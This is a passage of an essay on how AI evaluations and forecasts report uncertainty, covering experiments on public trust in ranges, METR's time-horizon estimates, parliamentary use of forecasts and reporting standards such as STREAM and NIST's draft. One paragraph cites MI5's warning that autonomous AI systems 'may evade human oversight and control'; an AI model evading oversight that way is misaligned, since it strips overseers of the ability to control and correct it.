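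The study by Friedman and colleagues is good evidence against the fear that any number creates an illusion of rigor, but it provides little evidence about spurious digits. It compared 65% with "likely", not with 65.3%, and did not test whether an interval would have changed people's decisions. Some participants may also have taken "likely" to mean more than 65%, in which case the percentage simply gave them worse odds.

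In a second experiment, participants had to produce estimates themselves, and those who answered in percentages were indeed more overconfident than those who chose from seven phrases. They were estimating the chances that statements about world affairs were true, such as that Russia's economy grew in 2014. The difference was larger among people who were poor at the task. Friedman and colleagues had suggested a possible reason, which is that someone who is nearly sure may start at 100% and come down only to 90% or 95%, whereas "very likely" covers anything from 80% up.

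### Whether an interval costs trust

Researchers and officials sometimes leave out uncertainty because they expect to lose the public's trust if they disclose it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some people read only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the United Kingdom. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

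Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison with COVID-19 figures in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023). The table shows how much each group's trust, on a seven-point scale, differed from that of people who saw only the estimate. An asterisk marks differences that could easily be due to chance.

| Experiment | Trust in the number, with a range | Trust in the number, with a sentence | Trust in its source, with a range | Trust in its source, with a sentence |
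|---|---|---|---|---|
| First online experiment, 1,122 people | −0.21* | −1.01 | +0.03* | −0.36 |
| COVID-19 hospital rates, 10,519 people in 12 countries | −0.15 | −0.26 | −0.06* | −0.12 |
| COVID-19 deaths, 2,309 people in the UK | +0.11* | −0.36 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Giving a range reduces readers' trust little or not at all, and a vague admission of uncertainty reduces it more. In a test on the BBC News website, 1,531 participants read a live article that gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" had no detectable effect on their trust in the figure or the statisticians.

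Most of these intervals were much narrower than METR's for Claude Opus 4.5, whose upper end is 11 times its lower end. But in one experiment, van der Bles and colleagues told participants that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000, which is even wider in proportion. Trust in the number still did not fall significantly, but it fell by about half a point when they wrote the same uncertainty as ±99,000.

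Readers may tolerate intervals partly because they pay little attention to them. Halving or doubling the width of a range had no clear effect on how uncertain people thought the number was. In the British COVID-19 study, people who saw a forecast of 591 deaths a day with a range of 371 to 1,081 thought it was no more uncertain than people who saw only the 591 did. Adding "around" or "estimated" to a number had no clear effect either, so the "around" in METR's "around 4 hours 49 minutes" probably does little to warn readers. Publishing an interval is therefore unlikely to make readers trust METR much less, but it may not correct a false impression of precision.

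In one experiment, changing the date of an AI forecast by decades had little effect on public attitudes. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told groups of American adults that AI able to replace many workers would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. The abstract of *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the 2,440 participants generally showed no more concern about job loss when the date was nearer, and no more support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or retraining. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that only the 2060 date significantly increased worry on its own, perhaps because it seemed more believable. Moving a forecast by a month is therefore unlikely to change the public's policy preferences, though officials who plan budgets and laws might be more sensitive to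 dates.

### Single numbers in government

The economist Charles Manski argues that policy analysis suffers from "incredible certitude". Analysts regularly make exact predictions about what a policy will do, even when these depend on unsupported assumptions or leaps of logic. His best-known example is the US Congressional Budget Office, which estimates how bills would affect the federal budget. Its director sends these estimates, called scores, to leaders of Congress with no measure of uncertainty, according to an article on the economics site VoxEU. Congress and the media followed the scores closely throughout the debate on the 2010 health care legislation, although the effects of such complex changes must be hard to foresee.

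Manski proposes instead that analysts make weaker assumptions and report the range of results they allow. Suppose a new tax credit costs $1,000 for each person who claims it, and analysts know only that between 2 million and 5 million people will do so. The cost is then between $2 billion and $5 billion. An analyst who assumes 3 million claimants can report exactly $3 billion, but the extra precision comes entirely from the assumption. Manski writes that some scientists are comfortable reporting such ranges, while many others keep to point estimates even when the support for them is weak.

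A defender of single scores can reply that a legislature needs a shared number to make decisions. Suppose a rule forbids bills that increase the deficit, and one bill could do anything from saving $100 billion to costing $50 billion. Supporters would quote the saving and opponents the cost, and nobody could say whether the bill complied. An official estimate of a $30 billion saving would settle the question. Such a number is partly a convention, like the compute thresholds in AI laws. Sarin (2026) writes in *Broken Budgeting* that members of Congress often refuse to vote without a score.

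This is a good argument for having one official estimate, but not for leaving out the uncertainty. The CBO could publish a range around its score, and Congress could still apply its rules to the central figure. The experiments on trust suggest that the CBO would lose little credibility. The harder problem is that a lobby group could publish an exact figure that contradicted the CBO's, and some readers might prefer it, just as Yaniv and Foster's participants preferred the narrow range. But single scores also mislead people. Rutgers Bloustein School's *Prisoners of Their Own Device* says that it is far easier to report the CBO's point estimates as facts, and quotes an economist who says that the office's models contain a "lot more uncertainty" than its reports portray.

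### METR's doubling time

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow reached policymakers without its 95% interval. The current version of the original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Its abstract rounds this to approximately seven months. In February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) repeated "roughly every seven months" for an audience of governments. The passage omits the interval but keeps caveats about the 80% success rate and about messier tasks.

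The report's opening list of developments describes the same progress without a doubling time. According to the list, AI agents can now "reliably" complete some tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. If these lengths are 80% horizons, "reliably" allows for one failure in five, which a minister who reads only the opening pages could easily miss.

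Leaving out the interval probably did little harm, since a doubling time anywhere between five and a half and eight months means rapid growth. It mattered more that some news reports left out what METR had measured. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, on a local radio station's website, said that AI was "getting twice as good" every seven months. Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* did explain that the doubling applied to the length of certain software tasks.

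Governments could not have seen from METR's interval that progress was about to speed up, either, because it accounted for chance in the choice of tasks but not for a change in the rate of progress. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fitted a trend to the time horizons of leading models from before the era of coding agents. All eight later models were above the trend, with horizons a median of 3.6 times as long as predicted. At a doubling every 207 days, that is about a year of extra progress. Even if the true doubling time had been 166 days, the fast end of METR's interval, a gap of that size would have taken more than four years to develop.

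Britain's AI Security Institute calculates similar doubling times from its own cybersecurity tests. Its estimate was 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months by February 2026. The institute warns that its fitted curve is "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". Between those two estimates, the minister Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords that the institute had reported "a sharp rise in AI capabilities" over 18 months, with continued growth "almost certain" (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026). Her answer gave no doubling time, so it stayed true when the institute revised its eight-month estimate. But it also gave the Lords no way to tell how fast capabilities were growing.

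### *AI 2027* and a warning without numbers

Four days earlier, on January 22, Lord Pitkeathley had asked the government about its preparations for advanced AI, according to Parallel Parliament. In a follow-up question he cited "the risks highlighted by analyses such as AI 2027", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. He asked how the government was preparing with international partners, and whether the Lords could better coordinate their own work on AI. He took a general sense of danger and speed from the scenario. The only date in his question was the one in the title, and he did not mention the scenario's plot or its March 2027 date for a superhuman coder.

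On February 3, Baroness Berger thanked a colleague for saying that superintelligent AI was expected "over the course of the next couple of years", and asked when the government would regulate AI (Parallel Parliament). Nothing in her question links that date to *AI 2027*, whose authors then expected superintelligence later. In January, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder, a much easier milestone, was late 2029. Berger gave no probability, so a listener could not tell whether the date was a best guess or an early possibility.

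A warning with no number received more attention than Lord Pitkeathley's brief reference to *AI 2027*. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had spoken of potential future risks from autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". Lord Fairfax made this the basis of a Lords debate on January 8 (Parallel Parliament), for which the House of Lords Library prepared a briefing. A debate is much less than a change in policy, however, and MI5's authority probably mattered more than the wording. Lord Fairfax also considered superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity before the warning.

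The "cannot rule out" findings in developers' safety tests are a better example of vague wording that was followed by a change in decisions. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies, including Anthropic, added safeguards to new models in 2025 after such findings about biological weapons.

These examples show which parts of a figure reached policymakers, but not why anyone used it. Lord Pitkeathley might have cited *AI 2027* because of its vivid story, famous authors or publicity, and he might have asked the same question if the scenario had given no months. To learn whether precision mattered, researchers would have to give comparable officials the same forecast with and without the month, as Friedman and colleagues did with percentages and words.

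### Waiting for better numbers

Wide uncertainty can also become an excuse for delay. Kerr and colleagues mention the concern that sceptics and political opponents use uncertainty to challenge policymakers. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench ineffective rules, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Friedman and colleagues found that percentages made officials more willing to wait, but they point out that acting on incomplete information is sometimes the right choice.

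Waiting makes sense if better evidence is likely to arrive in time and the delay would do little harm. A wide interval does not establish either condition, just as the dispute over catastrophe probabilities does not show that the risk is small. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to estimate that AI would reach a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A government that needs two years to pass a law and prepare to enforce it could wait until mid-2029 to be ready by the late end of that range, but it had to start in mid-2026 to be ready by the early end.

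Even mid-2026 may have been too late. *The Customer Is the Builder* projects that AI will reach a 50% success rate on week-long tasks around December 2026 if the recent trend continues. A working month is about two doublings longer than a 40-hour week, so AI would reach the same success rate on month-long tasks in about August 2027 at four months per doubling, or in early 2028 at the old rate of seven months. Both dates are earlier than the range Kwa and colleagues gave. The projection concerns benchmark tasks and does not establish when AI could reliably build and maintain complete software products, so a government might reasonably hesitate to base costly rules on it. But it could start drafting them, since it can easily drop a draft if progress slows and cannot recover two lost years if progress continues.

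## How to report an AI evaluation or forecast

Most published AI results still come without any measure of uncertainty. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, August 2026) reviewed studies of whether hiring software treats people fairly. Of 28 reported results, 21 were point estimates only. Of the other seven, four gave some measure of variability for every figure and three did so for only some figures.

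The review's headline figure of 75% also needs an interval, which runs from 57% to 87% if the 28 results are a sample of such work. That is consistent with Bean and colleagues, who found no uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in 84% of language-model benchmarks. The hiring studies come from a survey published in 2025, so they don't show whether practice has improved since.

### Model reports, charts and databases

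*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) graded the spring 2025 safety reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found gaps in all three. The developers had all used a version of the same virology test, but only Google gave labelled confidence intervals for it. Google left out the human expert scores that the other two included. No report included an example question or a concrete description of the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

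By 2026 developers were adding error bars to their charts more often, but many of the bars had no clear label. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, found that most showed one standard error each way, and that METR's time-horizon chart was the only one with clearly labelled 95% intervals. Anthropic described some of its bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". If that means resampling a model's attempts at each problem, the bars leave out the error from the choice of problems, which is often larger.

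The largest survey of current practice, *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, June 2026), gathered about 102,000 published results on 635 benchmarks. (The paper gives the total as 101,843 in one place and 101,955 in another.) In 96.5% of cases, the publisher had left out at least one setting needed to rerun the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organization had reported a result.

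Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5 points in 94 of 181 cases. For the model QwQ-32B on the exam MMLU-Pro, three sources reported 76.40, 70.41 and 11.96. They must have run or scored the exam differently, because chance variation in the questions can't explain a 64-point gap. Reporting the scores to hundredths of a point doesn't help readers find out what the sources did differently.

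### What the standards require

STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025, has 28 criteria, one of which covers uncertainty. To meet the minimum, a developer must report a measure such as a standard error or confidence interval beside each score and state the interval's confidence level. For full credit, it must also give the number of runs and show the uncertainty in text, a table or a clearly labelled graph. Full credit on a separate criterion requires reporting uncertainty for human experts' scores too.

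STREAM lets developers choose which measure of uncertainty to report, so a developer could earn full credit with an interval that leaves out most of the uncertainty. In STREAM's model answer, an invented system scores 47.3%, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5% from 10 runs. Another of its examples gives the standard deviation as 8.2 points. Dividing that by √10 and doubling the result gives 5.2, the margin in the model answer, so the interval seems to cover only the variation between runs. A third example describes a test with 48 questions. If each were simply right or wrong, the choice of questions would give a margin of about 14 points.

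Evaluation Cards is a public database and website designed to work even when developers fill in little. It collects results from existing sources and shows which details are missing, who reported each score, and whether sources agree. The field for uncertainty is optional. The agreement check flags any gap above 5 points and ignores sampling error, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge. On a 30-question test, two answers are worth 6.7 points, so the check will flag differences due only to chance. It will also miss a 3-point gap on a 10,000-question test, where chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large.

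*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, introduced a draft guide in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and advises evaluators not to generalize beyond what a benchmark covers (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). A second NIST document, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), explains how to calculate the uncertainty. Under its approach, evaluators state whether a score describes the benchmark's fixed questions or the wider universe of questions, because the usual formula gives too wide an interval for the fixed questions. It also shows how a mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty and each AI system's ability, can narrow the interval for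 the wider universe, though it requires more assumptions.

All of this guidance is voluntary, and most of the evidence that it has been adopted comes from official bodies using one another's work. In July an international network of government AI institutes based its own guide, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), on the NIST draft. A post from Canada's innovation ministry, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, refers readers to both and proposes that almost all evaluations include confidence intervals. NIST has since issued a draft on measuring uplift, which is open for comment until February 2027. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to imposing an obligation, since according to NAAIMES it requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

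There is less evidence about developers. Reed and colleagues graded reports published before STREAM, so their results are a baseline and can't show whether developers comply with it. Anthropic's September 2026 report gives intervals for many of its results, which is an improvement on how its spring 2025 report presented the virology test, but STREAM may not be the reason.

### Printing a single result

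Error bars should show a 95% confidence interval by default, rather than a standard error. A bar of one standard error each way has only about a 68% chance of containing the true value, and Arawjo cites research showing that people read it as near certainty. Readers can double the bar to approximate a 95% interval for large tests, but not for small ones, where the correct interval is lopsided. Standard errors still belong in the data file because they are useful to anyone who wants to combine results. Every chart needs a label identifying what its error bars show.

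The number of runs is harder to settle because extra runs cost money, especially in tests of agents. If a tester can afford a fixed number of attempts and has plenty of questions, trying many questions once each gives a more precise score than trying a few repeatedly. Repeats become worthwhile once the questions run out, and how much they help depends on the test. NIST gives the example of two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models answered each question fairly consistently in the set about simple tables, but they were more likely to change their answers between attempts in the set about whether arguments are logically valid, so repeats would help more there.

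Even when a model's answers vary between runs, additional runs soon add little precision. If a model scores 80% on 500 questions and half of the variance comes from differences between runs, going from one run to five narrows the margin of error from 3.5 points to 2.7. Another five runs would double the cost and narrow it by only a tenth of a point. An evaluator can first repeat a random subset of the questions to see how much the answers vary. NAAIMES tells evaluators to weigh statistical power against budget and leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. An evaluator with money for only one run can still report an interval, since the standard formula needs only the score and the number of questions.

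In text for general readers, the simplest rule is to round the margin of error to one significant figure and the score to match. A score of 79.2% with a margin of 3.6 points becomes 79%, plus or minus 4 points. In a technical table, two significant figures for the margin are reasonable, as in NIST's rule for calibration laboratories, so the tenths can stay.

Rounding destroys information that other researchers need, so they should be able to get the exact values. The best way to provide them is a downloadable file with unrounded scores and a pass or fail for every attempt at every question. Anyone can then recalculate the interval, group related questions or compare two models. ISED warns that published questions can end up in the training data of later models, but the file can identify questions by number and leave out the text.

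When a test is saturated, the useful figure is the highest failure rate the results still allow, such as "below 1%" after 300 independent trials without a failure. But a test can also stop distinguishing between models at scores well below 100%. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on the virology test when they had to pick one answer. When the test's makers later asked for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have hit its ceiling. A confidence interval around 59% would not have revealed such a ceiling, so when scores are close together, an evaluator should try a harder version before reporting that two models are equal.

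A report that compares two models should give the difference between their scores, with its own confidence interval. ISED gives the example of two models that score 83 and 87 on the same 100 questions, and cites their overlapping intervals as a reason to doubt that the second is better. The doubt is justified, but overlap is a poor test of whether one model is better. In the strongest case for the second model, it correctly answered every question that the first did, plus four more questions. If the two were equally good, four disagreements would all favour the same model one time in eight, which is too often to rule out luck. On larger tests, intervals can overlap even when the difference is real. Arawjo notes that when two 95% intervals just touch, the chance of so large a gap between equally good models is only about 0.6%.

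### Three published figures, rewritten

Ghosh and colleagues use "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" as an example of a claim that hides too much. Their database traces it to MATH-500, a version of the benchmark with 500 questions. If the score comes from one run, the model got three of them wrong. A fuller report would be:

> GPT-5 correctly answered about 99% of the 500 questions in MATH-500 (95% interval 98.3% to 99.8%). The interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of questions, but not for mistakes in the answer key or the effect of the tester's prompts. The result depends most on the assumption that GPT-5 had not learned the answers in training.

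The interval keeps its decimals because rounding it to "98% to 100%" would suggest that the model might never fail. The last sentence matters because the test is public, so GPT-5 could have memorized some of the answers. If it had memorized half of them, all three of its errors would have come from the other 250 questions, and its failure rate on unfamiliar questions would be 1.2% instead of 0.6%.

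METR's estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 came with an interval, so it needs less work:

> Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about 5 hours (95% interval 2 to 20 hours). The interval accounts for the choice of tasks and chance variation between attempts, but not for errors in the human completion times or in the shape of the fitted curve. The result depends most on the human times, and errors in them could plausibly double or halve it.

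"Twice" rounds down the factor of 2.3 from ErnestScribbler's analysis. For Opus 4.6, the last sentence should also mention the few public tasks that raised its estimate. The word "software" has to stay because horizons differ so much between kinds of task.

For the arrival date, take Kokotajlo's August 2026 median of November 2027 for an automated coder:

In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds that by late 2027 a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. He gave an 80% chance that this would happen between early 2027 and spring 2030. That range expresses his own judgement and doesn't account for his disagreement with two colleagues, who used the same model and estimated early 2029 and early 2030. It also assumes that no government slows AI down. The forecast date depends most on how much AI already speeds up engineers.

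In the project's simplest model, the lowest estimate of that speed-up delays the date by about two years, far more than the alternatives for the other inputs do. A forecaster should also print earlier medians beside the new one. Kokotajlo's median moved by two years between January and August, and readers can learn more about its resilience from that change than from a paragraph of caveats. The exact month can go in the data file for anyone who later scores the forecast.

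Each rewrite is too long for a headline or chart label, but either can still give a rounded estimate and its range. "About 5 hours (2 to 20)" takes little more space than "4 hours 49 minutes", and the rest can go in a caption.

### When the interval is itself too precise

An interval that covers only sampling error can itself be spuriously precise. Wilson and colleagues show this with earlier data on how language models rank job applicants. The applicants' résumés were equally suited to each job, but the names on them suggested either white men or Black men. For each ranking, the researchers treated the top 50 as selected and divided the lower of the two groups' selection rates by the higher. Under a common American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 counts as discrimination.

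The model GritLM fell below the 0.8 threshold in 55.41% of rankings (95% interval 54.11% to 56.70%). That threshold is based on legal tradition, and others are in use. With a threshold of 0.666, based on statistical significance, the figure drops to 20.72% (19.67% to 21.75%). Each interval is less than 3 points wide, but changing the threshold moves the result by about 35 points.

Careful wording about what an interval covers will help some readers, but a second number, calculated under a different assumption, helps more. Wilson and colleagues suggest reporting that the chance of harm is between 19.67% and 56.70%. Printing "about 55% under the 0.8 rule and about 21% under the stricter test for discrimination" would be clearer, because the threshold is a choice, and a reader who has already chosen one needs only the figure for it. A merged range makes more sense when the doubt is about a fact,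 such as how long METR's tasks take people. Nobody can calculate the effect of every assumption, so the evaluator should pick the one that changes the result most and report the size of the change.

A sampling interval is useful even though it leaves out some sources of error, such as the choice of graders and prompts. It usually gives the least uncertainty a result can have, which is enough to reject many claims. If two models' scores differ by less than chance in the selection of questions could produce, the ranking is unsupported, and no further study of graders or prompts is needed to show it. However, a narrow interval doesn't prove that the result is right.

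### Looking worse than a rival

Suppose one company reports 80% (76% to 83%) on a 500-question test and its competitor reports 81.0%. Some customers will prefer the second figure. The experiments on trust suggest that people trust a source only slightly less when it gives a range, but they didn't compare two rival sources side by side, and people often prefer the narrower estimate. So the company that reports its uncertainty may lose business by doing so. Ghosh and colleagues found 180 cases in which both a developer and an outside tester had reported on the same model and benchmark. The outside testers supplied 16.6% of the basic settings needed for a rerun and the developers supplied none, as one would expect if developers gain nothing from disclosure.

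Other people can remove most of the disadvantage on public benchmarks. Anyone who knows the test has 500 questions can calculate that the competitor's 81.0% has a margin of about 3.4 points. Leaderboards and journalists could print that margin for every company, whether or not the company did. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* warns companies that their cards will show what they did not disclose, and treats a missing detail as a claim the developer chose not to make. The database could do the same for uncertainty by making it a required field, or by filling in a basic interval wherever the number of questions is known.

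Outsiders have a harder time checking private tests, because they may not know how many questions there were or what a "±" means. Anthropic's uplift trial for Opus 4, for example, used a "±" that nobody outside the company can define. With private tests, an honest developer stays at a disadvantage until a regulator or an agreement among the companies makes them all report in the same way.
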